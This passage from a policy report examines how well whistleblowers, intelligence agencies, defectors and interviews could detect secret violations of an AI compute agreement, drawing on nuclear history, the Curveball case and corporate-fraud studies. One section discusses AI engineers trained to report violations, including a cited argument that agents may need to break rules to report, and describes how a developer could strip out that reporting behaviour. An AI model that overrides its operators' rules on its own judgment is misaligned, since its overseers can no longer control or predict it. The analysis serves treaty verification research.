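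*p* could be higher or lower under a compute agreement. A foreign Verifier could offer insiders protected meetings, rewards and asylum, which none of the three leakers had. But all three cases happened in the United States, and people in a more repressive state may be less willing to talk. More studies of known whistleblowers would not settle the question. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that most of the whistleblowers had suffered retaliation, but it covers only cases that somebody reported, so it can't be used to estimate how many other people knew and kept quiet.

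### One team against three layers

Several unreliable layers can make a good system if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the three human layers has a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation. If the layers are independent, at least one will detect it 78 percent of the time.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the Prover's team is small, vetted and watched closely enough to defeat all three layers, and that otherwise each layer has an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation. Each layer still detects 40 percent of violations overall. But together they detect only 50 percent, so the second and third layers add 10 percentage points instead of 38.

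Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but the three human layers probably aren't, because keeping the team small weakens all of them. A smaller team has fewer potential whistleblowers, fewer stories to keep consistent and fewer targets for recruitment. They also think the human layers are unlikely to be robust against small-scale use of a frontier model, because so few people need to take part.

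The overlap is only partial, because a loyal engineer may still carry a tapped phone or forget part of a rehearsed story. But a hardware layer would probably add more than another human one, since vetting the staff doesn't reduce the number of chips they need. In the second example, an independent hardware layer with a 40 percent chance of detection would raise the total from 50 to 70 percent.

The human layers could help where hardware checks fail. If a Prover trained a model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, equipment designed for AI chips would miss it. Baker and colleagues expect such a network would involve many accomplices, any of whom could reveal it.

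### How many people an AI project needs

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three prominent AI models from 2023 and 2024. The last two columns below show the simple model's results for their counts, again with an illustrative *p* of 0.5 percent.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Yearly chance of a report, core only | Yearly chance of a report, all |
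|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 35% | 76% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 67% | 93% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 97% | over 99% |

These counts are now mainly of historical interest. The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably omit many people who could report something, such as data center builders and suppliers' staff. The GPT-4 figures also exclude Microsoft, which helped with the infrastructure.

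The lists may also overstate *N*, because they include everyone who openly helped make a permitted model, while *N* counts only people who know enough to report a violation. The supervised computer in the proposed whistleblower program is meant to raise *N*.

Automation could make the teams smaller. If AI systems reduced a 300-person team to 60 people, the chance of a report would fall from 78 percent to 26 percent. Some people might remain even if AI could do all the engineering. Baker and colleagues mention organizational leaders, staff who build or maintain data centers, and people who oversee AI systems, especially if the rules require significant human oversight.

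Automation would do more to hide a false declaration than a secret data center, because it would replace AI staff but not builders, guards and suppliers. A Prover looking for the weakest check would then be more likely to falsify its declarations than to build in secret. Requiring human overseers would keep more people informed, but the Prover would probably choose those overseers.

The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of this risk, because the company might keep all its engineers and give them more projects. A Verifier would learn more from the number of people needed to complete a large training run, and from how many of them could tell what the run was for.

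### AI systems that report violations

If AI systems do AI engineering work, they could perhaps report violations too. Baker and colleagues propose training all automated AI engineers to do so. Scher and Thiergart list a related option, in which states agree that models will not help anyone violate international treaties. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that whistleblowing by artificial agents needs protection and should perhaps be compulsory. They observe that an agent must sometimes break one rule to follow the rules as a whole. Their short position paper doesn't show how well such agents would work.

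A thousand AI engineers that are copies of one model have the same training, so they would tend to make the same decision about whether to report. Counting each as an independent insider would therefore be a mistake, and their contribution to *N* may be closer to one than to a thousand.

The Prover could also remove the reporting behavior, or use a model that never had it. The people who did this might report it, but there could be very few of them. If it took five people, each with a 0.5 percent chance of reporting in a year, the chance that at least one of them would report that year would be about 2.5 percent.

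Sending the report would also be difficult. An AI system in a secure data center can contact the Verifier only if the Prover allows outgoing messages, and an honest company has good reason to block unexplained ones, since they could carry stolen model weights. There could also be many false alarms. A system that handled a million tasks a year and wrongly flagged a violation in one of every 100,000 would send ten mistaken reports a year.

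The Verifier would have to confirm that the AI engineers had the required training, and for that it must know which models the Prover's chips are running. Hardware layers are supposed to show this, so AI whistleblowers would be least dependable in the early years of an agreement, before that hardware is ready.

AI auditors may be a better use of the same abilities. Baker and colleagues describe them as agents that would examine a Prover's models, data and code, and design new tests as they learned more. Inspectors could erase an agent's memory of confidential material afterward, which they can't do with a human auditor. If the agent ran on computers that both sides had secured, the Prover couldn't secretly retrain it. Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough, and an auditor would still see only what the Prover had declared.

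## What intelligence agencies and defectors have found and missed

Governments have hidden weapons programs with far larger staffs than any AI team in the examples above, some for more than a decade. The six cases in the table give a rough idea of how well agencies and defectors expose programs that a state has planned to keep secret. The staff numbers are the least reliable column, since only a few of these governments ever opened their records. The Biopreparat figure comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director who defected in 1992.

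| Program | Approximate staff | Years hidden from the public | What first exposed it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat (Soviet biological weapons) | 30,000 | About 15, to 1989 | The defector Vladimir Pasechnik | American and British visitors in part, from 1991; Russia's president in 1992 |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment before 1991 | Several thousand in the nuclear program | About 9 | A defector, after the 1991 war | UN and IAEA inspectors |
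| South African nuclear weapons | A few hundred on the weapons themselves | Suspected from 1977, admitted in 1993 | Satellite images of a test site | IAEA inspectors, after South Africa had disarmed |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | No reliable figure | About 2, to 2002 | An exiled opposition group | IAEA inspectors, in 2003 |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | No reliable figure | At least 2, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | IAEA inspectors, within weeks |
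| Syria's reactor | No reliable figure | About 6, to 2007 | Photographs that Israel obtained | The IAEA, in 2011, as "very likely" a reactor |

### How the secrets came out

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Western agencies had suspected illegal work since at least 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. They did not understand how large the program was until October 1989, when Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris.

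Biopreparat is evidence against the view that large teams will leak. Grimes's method, applied to 30,000 people over 15 years, gives each person about a 1.5 in a million chance per year of exposing the program, which is lower than in any of his three American cases. Many of the 30,000 presumably didn't know what their work was for, so the chance for an informed person was higher. But an informed person also needed an opportunity to talk to outsiders. Pasechnik talked when he was abroad, and most of his colleagues could not travel. A Verifier's office near the workplace, which staff would visit routinely, is meant to provide that opportunity.

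Iraq hid much of its nuclear work close to where inspectors worked. The IAEA regularly visited the research center at Tuwaitha to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. They used large electromagnets. Western analysts weren't looking for this method, which the United States had tried in the Second World War and then abandoned. A defector described the program after the 1991 war. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, and Iraq admitted to the program in July. The inspectors had unusually broad rights because Iraq had just lost the war.

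The detection tools of the late Cold War, including intelligence that governments shared with inspectors, failed in one important case: Iraq ran a large program for years with inspectors in the country. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* therefore seems generous in considering those tools relatively robust at detecting violations into the 1990s. It does acknowledge that North Korea's activities in the early 1990s showed how hard it was to verify that a state's declarations were complete and accurate, and that Iran's covert work and the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan showed that passive inspections were not enough.

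Outsiders learned of Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow before either began enriching uranium. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002, though whether it had its own sources or was passing on another government's intelligence remains disputed. Iran argued that its safeguards agreement did not yet oblige it to declare the plant, because it had not brought in nuclear material. A Prover could make a similar argument about a large building that has power and cooling but no chips yet. American, British and French agencies had watched Fordow for some time before their leaders announced it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA about it. The public record therefore overstates how long Fordow was hidden from the governments that mattered most.

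Syria built a nuclear reactor in the desert, inside a building that didn't look like a reactor from above. Photographs taken inside convinced Israel that it was one, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. Syria then cleared the ground and put up a new building. The IAEA could not visit until June 2008, and only in 2011 did it conclude, based partly on uranium particles in samples from the site, that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. An AI cluster would leave no comparable physical traces. Once the owner has moved the chips and wiped the disks, an inspector may find an empty hall with a large power supply and no sign of what ran there.

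Intelligence agencies can also identify a site without knowing what is happening there. The Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares* recounts an American estimate from 1964, based on photographs taken three weeks earlier. The CIA correctly identified Lop Nor in China as a nuclear test site that would be ready in about two months. But it thought China would not have the material for a bomb until mid-1965, because it expected China to use plutonium from a small reactor at Baotou. China instead used enriched uranium, and tested a bomb that October. This kind of mistake would matter for data centers, because a Verifier mostly wants to know what is happening inside them.

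### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, twelve years after missing a real program in Iraq, American agencies told Congress that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The programs they reported did not exist. UN inspectors had left in December 1998, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the United States had no human source in Iraq reporting on banned weapons after that.

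Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the agencies called "Curveball". He had applied for asylum in Germany in 1999 and said he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that made biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and kept the Americans away from him, but passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports without checking whether he was reliable. CIA analysts found the reports convincing because they were detailed and technically plausible.

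There were reasons to doubt Curveball. An American who met him in 2000 came away with concerns. A CIA division chief later said that a German official had warned him in 2002 that Curveball might be inventing things, though the CIA's director denied receiving the warning. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that the trucks supposedly took through one site, and analysts explained it as Iraqi deception. Another source seemed to corroborate Curveball, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified that source as a fabricator and had not withdrawn his report. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council and said the account came from an eyewitness.

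After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed the work had begun. The CIA finally questioned him in person in March 2004 and soon declared his reports fabricated. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq, concluded in 2004 that the country had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program. The Senate committee found that most of the main judgments of October 2002 overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, and it blamed "group think". In Britain, the Butler review reported that the Secret Intelligence Service had come to doubt several of its main Iraqi sources. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb wrote in 2005 that American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about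 Iraq's weapons. The commission traced the judgment about mobile laboratories almost entirely to Curveball.

Besides relying on unreliable human sources, the agencies misjudged physical evidence and documents. The CIA believed that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets. Britain and the United States also cited Iraqi interest in uranium from Niger, relying partly on forged documents. Inspectors who returned in November 2002 and interviewed Iraqi scientists found no active program, but this did little to change the agencies' views.

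The inquiries disagree with some outside critics about the role of politics. The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that pressure from policymakers had changed the analysts' conclusions, though its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. Britain's Chilcot inquiry (2016), which did cover that, found that the government had presented its judgments with unjustified certainty. So the mistake can be explained without political pressure, even if politics made its consequences worse.

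Analysts had underestimated Iraq in 1991 and were determined not to do so again, which helped cause the failure of 2003. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of how three countries' agencies judged foreign nuclear programs, suggests that Iraq's deliberate vagueness, meant to deter Iran, probably also influenced American assessments.

A Verifier could guard against some of this by insisting on meeting any source whose report might lead to sanctions and by recording which reports depend on the same person. It could also decide in advance what findings would count against the source, so that it doesn't treat contradictory evidence, such as a wall in the wrong place, as proof that the Prover hides things well.

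### How often the estimates were right

Famous cases such as Iraq may be unrepresentative. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined the wider record in a 2014 study of American estimates of foreign nuclear programs. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states believed to have pursued nuclear weapons. It cataloged intelligence failures and found that overestimates were the most common.

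Koch's *Weapons grade* describes the research as it stood in 2010. Of the 16 countries studied, ranging from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery blamed many of the errors on existing policy, which he thought distorted analysts' conclusions. In the 1990s, for example, when there was some diplomatic contact with North Korea, estimates suggested it had a small number of plutonium bombs. After relations worsened in the early 2000s, analysts also warned of a uranium-enrichment program. Montgomery's main recommendation was to separate intelligence work from policy.

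North Korea turned out to be a poor example of a mistaken warning. In a June 2010 working paper, Montgomery considered the 2002 warnings about North Korean enrichment dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained about 2,000 centrifuges. The program existed, though this doesn't prove that the 2002 warnings had its size or timing right. A count of errors therefore depends a lot on when someone makes it.

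Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He used archives and declassification requests to compare how American, British, and East and West German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his count, the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and he considers Iraq in 2003 a major exception. He argues that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures but not routine correct estimates.

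*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) draws on nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Almost 80 percent of the testable assessments were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, an improvement the study attributes to learning from early failures. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts by agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts.

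These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. Suppose an agency assesses one country 20 times, and is right 18 times and exaggerates twice. A study that counts countries might record an overestimate, while one that counts assessments would record 90 percent accuracy. A forecast that many states will have the bomb in ten years is also more likely to be wrong than a report on what one state has built so far. The studies disagree more seriously about whether agencies tend to overestimate or underestimate threats, probably largely because they cover different cases.

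A high rate of correct estimates can also be a poor measure of detection. If five of 100 countries have secret programs, an agency that reports no program anywhere is right 95 percent of the time but has found none of them. The useful figure for a compute agreement is the share of real violations that agencies noticed in time, and none of these studies gives it.

Some of Bollfrass's other findings are more useful for AI. Agencies judged larger and more complex programs less accurately, particularly if they also produced nuclear energy. He was measuring whether analysts correctly judged how far a program had progressed, which is harder than noticing that it exists, so large programs could still be easier to detect. Progress would be similarly hard to judge in a large AI industry with many legal projects. Intelligence assessments were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. Even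 inspectors who only check the accounts of declared facilities make secret work harder to conceal, so a cooperative agreement could make its members' agencies more accurate. Diplomatic refusals also helped, because analysts could see which restrictions a government would not accept. Agencies were less accurate about programs that relied heavily on imports, although one might expect supply chains to make these programs easier to follow.

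*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* reconstructs such errors in Britain's intelligence assessments of India. In 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which overstated its abilities. In 1969 the committee predicted that India would have no nuclear capability within five years. It promised policymakers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full underground test, but added that India could probably prepare a mere demonstration secretly and at short notice. By December 1973 it judged India "very well placed to make a simple device". India tested a device in May 1974, calling the test peaceful, and policymakers did not get the promised six months' warning.

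Across both India and Argentina, the study found that American, British and West German agencies did not habitually exaggerate the risk, except where they expected an arms race. It also found that more information about a state's intentions did not necessarily make assessments more accurate. Both findings are worrying for AI, where Washington and Beijing already see themselves as in a race.

### The programs nobody found

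The table includes only programs that became public. If a state secretly built a weapon and then quietly dismantled it, no count of successes and failures would include the case. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) acknowledges that the public would not know about any nuclear weapons work that a state had kept secret well enough. States may also spread false information about their own or other states' programs.

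The same study gives reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programs are missing from the record. A weapon that nobody knows about does little to deter an attack, so its owner has a reason to reveal it. A new leader may also disclose what a previous one concealed, as South Africa's president did in 1993. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, all but Israel and South Africa quickly announced it. Some uncertainty remains. For example, the evidence is still mixed on whether a state secretly tested a nuclear weapon in September 1979 (the Vela incident).

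These reasons are weaker for AI. A government could use a forbidden model to write software, plan operations or design the next model without revealing that the model exists. It could also return the chips to legal work within hours. Nuclear history may therefore make secret AI projects look easier to find than they would be, because governments with secret nuclear programs often want them to be known eventually.

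Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one agency has found 12 secret programs and another has found 8, with 6 programs on both lists. The first agency found 6 of the second's 8, or 75 percent. If its 12 are also 75 percent of all programs, there are 16 in total. The two lists contain 14 different programs, which leaves 2 undiscovered. Biologists use this method to count fish, but it works badly for secret programs because allied agencies share leads and the best-hidden programs are hard for everyone to find. Both problems make the lists overlap more, so the estimate of what is missing comes out too low.

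Successful concealment would also distort any test of the human layers under an agreement. Ten years without a proven violation could mean that the system deterred cheating or that it failed to detect it. Mock inspections avoid this problem because the organizers know how many violations they planted.

### Losing sources in China

An agency can also lose the people who would have told it about a violation. In May 2017 the New York Times reported, citing current and former American officials, that China had broken up much of the CIA's network there between late 2010 and the end of 2012. According to the report, China killed at least a dozen of the agency's sources, and killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in total. In 2018 Foreign Policy put the deaths at about 30. The US government has never published an account, so these figures rest on anonymous officials.

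The cause is also uncertain. Some investigators suspected a traitor, and others thought China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. Both could be true. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defense secrets to China and received a 19-year sentence, but the public case against him did not establish that he caused the losses.

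If the reports are even roughly right, one break in a shared communication system can expose every agent who uses it, so twenty agents on the same system do not provide twenty independent chances of a report. After such a break, a Verifier that hears nothing about hidden clusters could mistake the silence for compliance when its sources are actually in prison.

Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, nevertheless argues that AI will make human sources more important. He is a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer (someone who recruits and handles agents) in Latin America, and he published the article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He gives three arguments, which he considers largely independent:

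- AI makes technical collection cheap, so a rival can match it. The advantage then comes from what only a person can obtain, such as leaders' intentions or data on computers with no outside connection. He compares this with horse racing, where statistical models once earned fortunes for a few bettors. Now that all serious bettors use them, instinct gives the winning edge.
- AI can flood electronic channels with fakes. If a government hides its real calls among ten times as many invented ones, only one intercepted call in eleven is real. An agent may know which calls took place, even without knowing what anyone said.
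- AI may make electronic messages unsafe, through better forgeries, phishing or attacks on encryption. Agencies could then return to old methods such as the dead drop, in which an agent leaves material in a hidden place for someone else to collect.

The losses in China support the last of these if a broken communication system caused them, but not if a traitor did, because someone inside an agency can betray agents who use dead drops just as easily.

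Mulligan acknowledges that security services can now watch suspected intelligence officers with cameras and small drones, keep the recordings, and use AI to search them for unusual behavior. Placing a paper cup on the ground too carefully may give away a dead drop. He thinks this surveillance has limits, because no service can investigate everyone who drops litter, though it can investigate every known or suspected intelligence officer who does. He therefore expects agencies to rely more on officers with no official link to their government.

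He also warns that AI will help fabricators like Curveball. Few people can invent a convincing career, keep supplying false reports and survive questioning. A language model running on a private computer could do much of this for a fabricator, and forge documents and pictures too. Agencies can also use AI to detect fabricators. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. If the Verifier can't reject false tips quickly, a growing number of them could use up the time it needs for real ones.

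Mulligan observes that many people who work on AI are uneasy about it, and that some may care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins. They might respond to an appeal to safety where money or patriotism would fail. Their concern about safety would also help a whistleblower program. Mulligan wants every case officer to have basic training in AI, because an officer who has never heard of a technology won't recognize a valuable remark about it.

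His argument doesn't show that agencies will detect more violations. It concerns the value of one more human report compared with other intelligence, and he says this value can rise while the total supply of human reports falls. An agency may value each source more when it has few of them. He also says his article is about what intelligence officers ought to do and makes few claims about current operations.

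### Could intelligence alone be enough for AI?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and fear of this would keep each state from trying. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

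The proposal needs good intelligence rather than inspectors, because a state can only sabotage a project if it knows about it and recognizes the danger before the project succeeds. Supporters of the proposal can point out that AI companies employ thousands of people, use ordinary office software and build enormous data centers, all of which a capable agency could target. Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because Israel learned about the project in time to stop it.

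Critics object that AI progress is much harder to observe than the Syrian reactor, which was one building with a recognizable purpose. An AI project might become dangerous through a better training method known to a few researchers, with no change to the building. A rival could see 200,000 chips and still not know whether they were serving customers or training a model that would change the balance of power. A copy of that model could also survive the loss of the data center. If states can't tell when a rival is close to the limit, they may act too late or attack without cause.

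Harack and colleagues, who are not assessing the deterrence proposal, reach a similar conclusion about agreements. They call methods that don't need the other state's cooperation "unilateral verification" and conclude that these can't reliably verify rules on AI computations. They reason that computing is universal, meaning that any suitable hardware can run a given computation, and fungible, meaning that one chip's work can replace another's. Satellites can show the rough scale of a data center, and other sources may suggest what chips it contains, but neither reveals what the chips are doing. Outsiders can't see most of the details of AI development by default.

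Spies and hackers could fill in some details. Harack and colleagues doubt that a state could depend on this, for reasons that fit the cases above:

- Access is unreliable, because the target's security practices change. A network that agents supplied for years can disappear, as the CIA's reportedly did in China.
- It may not be mutual. For an agreement to hold, each side must see enough of the other, and even great powers with excellent hackers cannot count on that.
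- It may be politically useless, because a state that reveals a violation may also reveal how it learned of it.

Unilateral methods were once enough. Every agreement controlling nuclear weapons before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on them, but those agreements mostly limited objects that a satellite could count.

Their pessimism comes partly from assuming, to make their proposals robust, that developers can train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that proves impractical, a state would have to build one gigantic site, and a rival could infer from the cost that it was training an immense model. Intelligence would then be considerably more useful, at least for finding the largest projects.

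Harack and colleagues still see a supporting role for intelligence. Agencies could compare what they learn with a state's declarations, which would make false declarations riskier. Accounting for chips would help the agencies in turn. No government can prove that it has no secret team, but the world has a limited number of chips. Each chip that inspectors account for is one that a hidden project can't use. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of a country's chips, its rivals' agencies would have to worry only about the remaining 5 percent and any chips made in secret.

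Their argument does not completely refute the deterrence proposal. Checking an agreement may require learning whether each model passed its tests, but for deterrence, states only need to notice a bid for dominance, which would probably be very large. An agency might be able to do that with satellites, electricity data and a few good sources. However, it would have no inspections, which seem to have made nuclear assessments more accurate. It would also be expecting an arms race, and agencies have tended to exaggerate in that situation. Before the Iraq war began in 2003, a mistaken estimate was debated in public for months. A government that planned to sabotage a training run in secret would not be delayed by such a debate, and it might never learn that the run was harmless.

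## How well whistleblowing and interviews detect hidden violations

Researchers can study whistleblowers more easily than spies, because regulators publish statistics on whistleblowing and many whistleblowers tell their own stories. But most of this evidence is about companies in countries with independent courts. The research on interviewing comes largely from laboratory experiments, although UN inspectors tried to question Iraqi weapons scientists in private shortly before the 2003 war.

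### What the SEC's figures measure

The SEC pays people whose original information leads to more than $1 million in penalties. In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The year before, it received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

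These figures show how much people use the program. They can't show what share of violations it detects, because that would require the total number of violations, including those nobody reported. A few people can also inflate the number of tips. The SEC attributes about 12,000 of its tips in 2025 to two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Without them, the number of tips rose by more than a third between 2024 and 2025, compared with about 8 percent for the official total.

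Awards are no better as a measure, because they come only after a case has ended in penalties and so depend on which cases the SEC brings and how quickly it finishes them. Its enforcement actions fell from 456 in 2025 to 348 in 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), while tips stayed about level and award money more than doubled. Smoak (2026), who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still sees signs in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the agency has become stingier with awards. In 2023 the agency awarded about $600 million, nearly half of it to one person.

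### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) started from alleged frauds rather than tips. They took shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed the weak suits, which left 216 cases. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the problem.

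Someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud in 152 cases. Employees exposed 17 percent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, and auditors about 10 percent. The SEC exposed only 7 percent. The best-known whistleblower was not always the first. Dyck and colleagues credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the Enron whistleblower.

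Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, and successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million each. Much of this fraud is in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14 percent of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for differences between industries, though health care workers may also have stronger ethical reasons to report.

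The study found no sign that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 increased reporting by employees. But the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. A compute agreement might therefore detect more violations by requiring some employees to check and report, as Scher's proposal for regular signed statements would, than by only promising not to punish anyone who comes forward.

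All 216 frauds in the study had come to light, so it could not show how many others stayed hidden. The 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave the same researchers a way to estimate this, because its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden. For example, if investigators found three times as much fraud among Andersen's former clients as elsewhere, only a third of fraud normally comes to light.

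*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that 29 to 52 percent of corporate frauds are detected, depending on the measure of fraud. The true rate may be lower, because some former clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen could have kept their frauds hidden even under scrutiny.

Together, the two studies allow an estimate of how often employees expose fraud. Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12 percent. If only a third of all frauds become known, employees were the first to expose about 4 percent of the total. This estimate is rough, because the studies define fraud differently and the first mostly predates the SEC's rewards. But it suggests that employees expose only a minority of frauds at large companies, even in a country with a free press and working courts.

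Whistleblower programs can also deter violations. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, studied the effect of the 2010 law that created the SEC program. Some American states already rewarded people for reporting fraud against the state, which could include fraud against state pension funds. Companies those funds had invested in were therefore already exposed to paid whistleblowers and served as a comparison group. The newly exposed companies became an estimated 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit accounting fraud. This is encouraging, especially since uncovering more fraud would by itself have raised the measured rate, but it also implies that most of the fraud continued.

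### What thirty whistleblowers did

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* looks more closely at the people who report. It draws its cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and 73 percent took place in the United States. Mauricio Baker, who led the RAND paper, supervised the study, so it is not an independent check on his proposals.

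At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90 percent knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. If this is typical, compartmentalization is a serious obstacle to whistleblowing, since very few people in the sample knew only a fragment of the wrongdoing.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. That is quick for corporate fraud, but a forbidden training run could be over in a few months. Half first told someone inside their organization, which would be a poor choice for someone whose own government had ordered the violation.

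The researchers found a moral motive in at least 26 cases, a grudge in at least 10 and a financial motive in 8. They tried to correct for whistleblowers' tendency to describe themselves as selfless, though nobody can do that fully. The small number of financial motives doesn't contradict the health care result, because only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them.

Before they reported, at least 43 percent of these people had feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act. A Verifier could reduce that doubt by visibly following up on tips, though this could put its sources at some risk. The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since between 57 and 67 percent experienced it and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half, although it helped those of at least 17 percent.

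Only four sought anonymity. The number is probably low because of the sample, since whistleblowers who stay anonymous seldom become famous. In the larger study of fraud, employees avoided identifying themselves in 45 percent of the cases they exposed. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

### AI companies: laws and disclosures

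California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some AI whistleblowers since 1 January 2026. At developers of the largest models, it covers staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

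The definition leaves out many people who might notice a hidden cluster, such as electricians and procurement officers, who don't manage safety incidents, and contractors, who aren't employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law to a government agency.

The European Union's protections are broader. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10^25 operations. An engineer who reported that a company had failed to do this would be providing almost exactly the kind of report a compute agreement needs. Neither the California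 law nor the EU directive pays rewards.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide, and anyone fired illegally could get their job back with double back pay. The bill does not appear to have become law as of December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

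There appears to be no large published survey of how willing AI employees are to report a violation to a regulator. Such a survey would be weak evidence anyway, because people may not do what they say they would. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange asked 138 students what they would do if an experimenter wanted their help persuading others to take part in a harmful study. About 65 percent said they would report him to an ethics committee. When the researchers actually made the request to 149 other students, who risked almost nothing by reporting it, 9 percent reported it and 77 percent complied.

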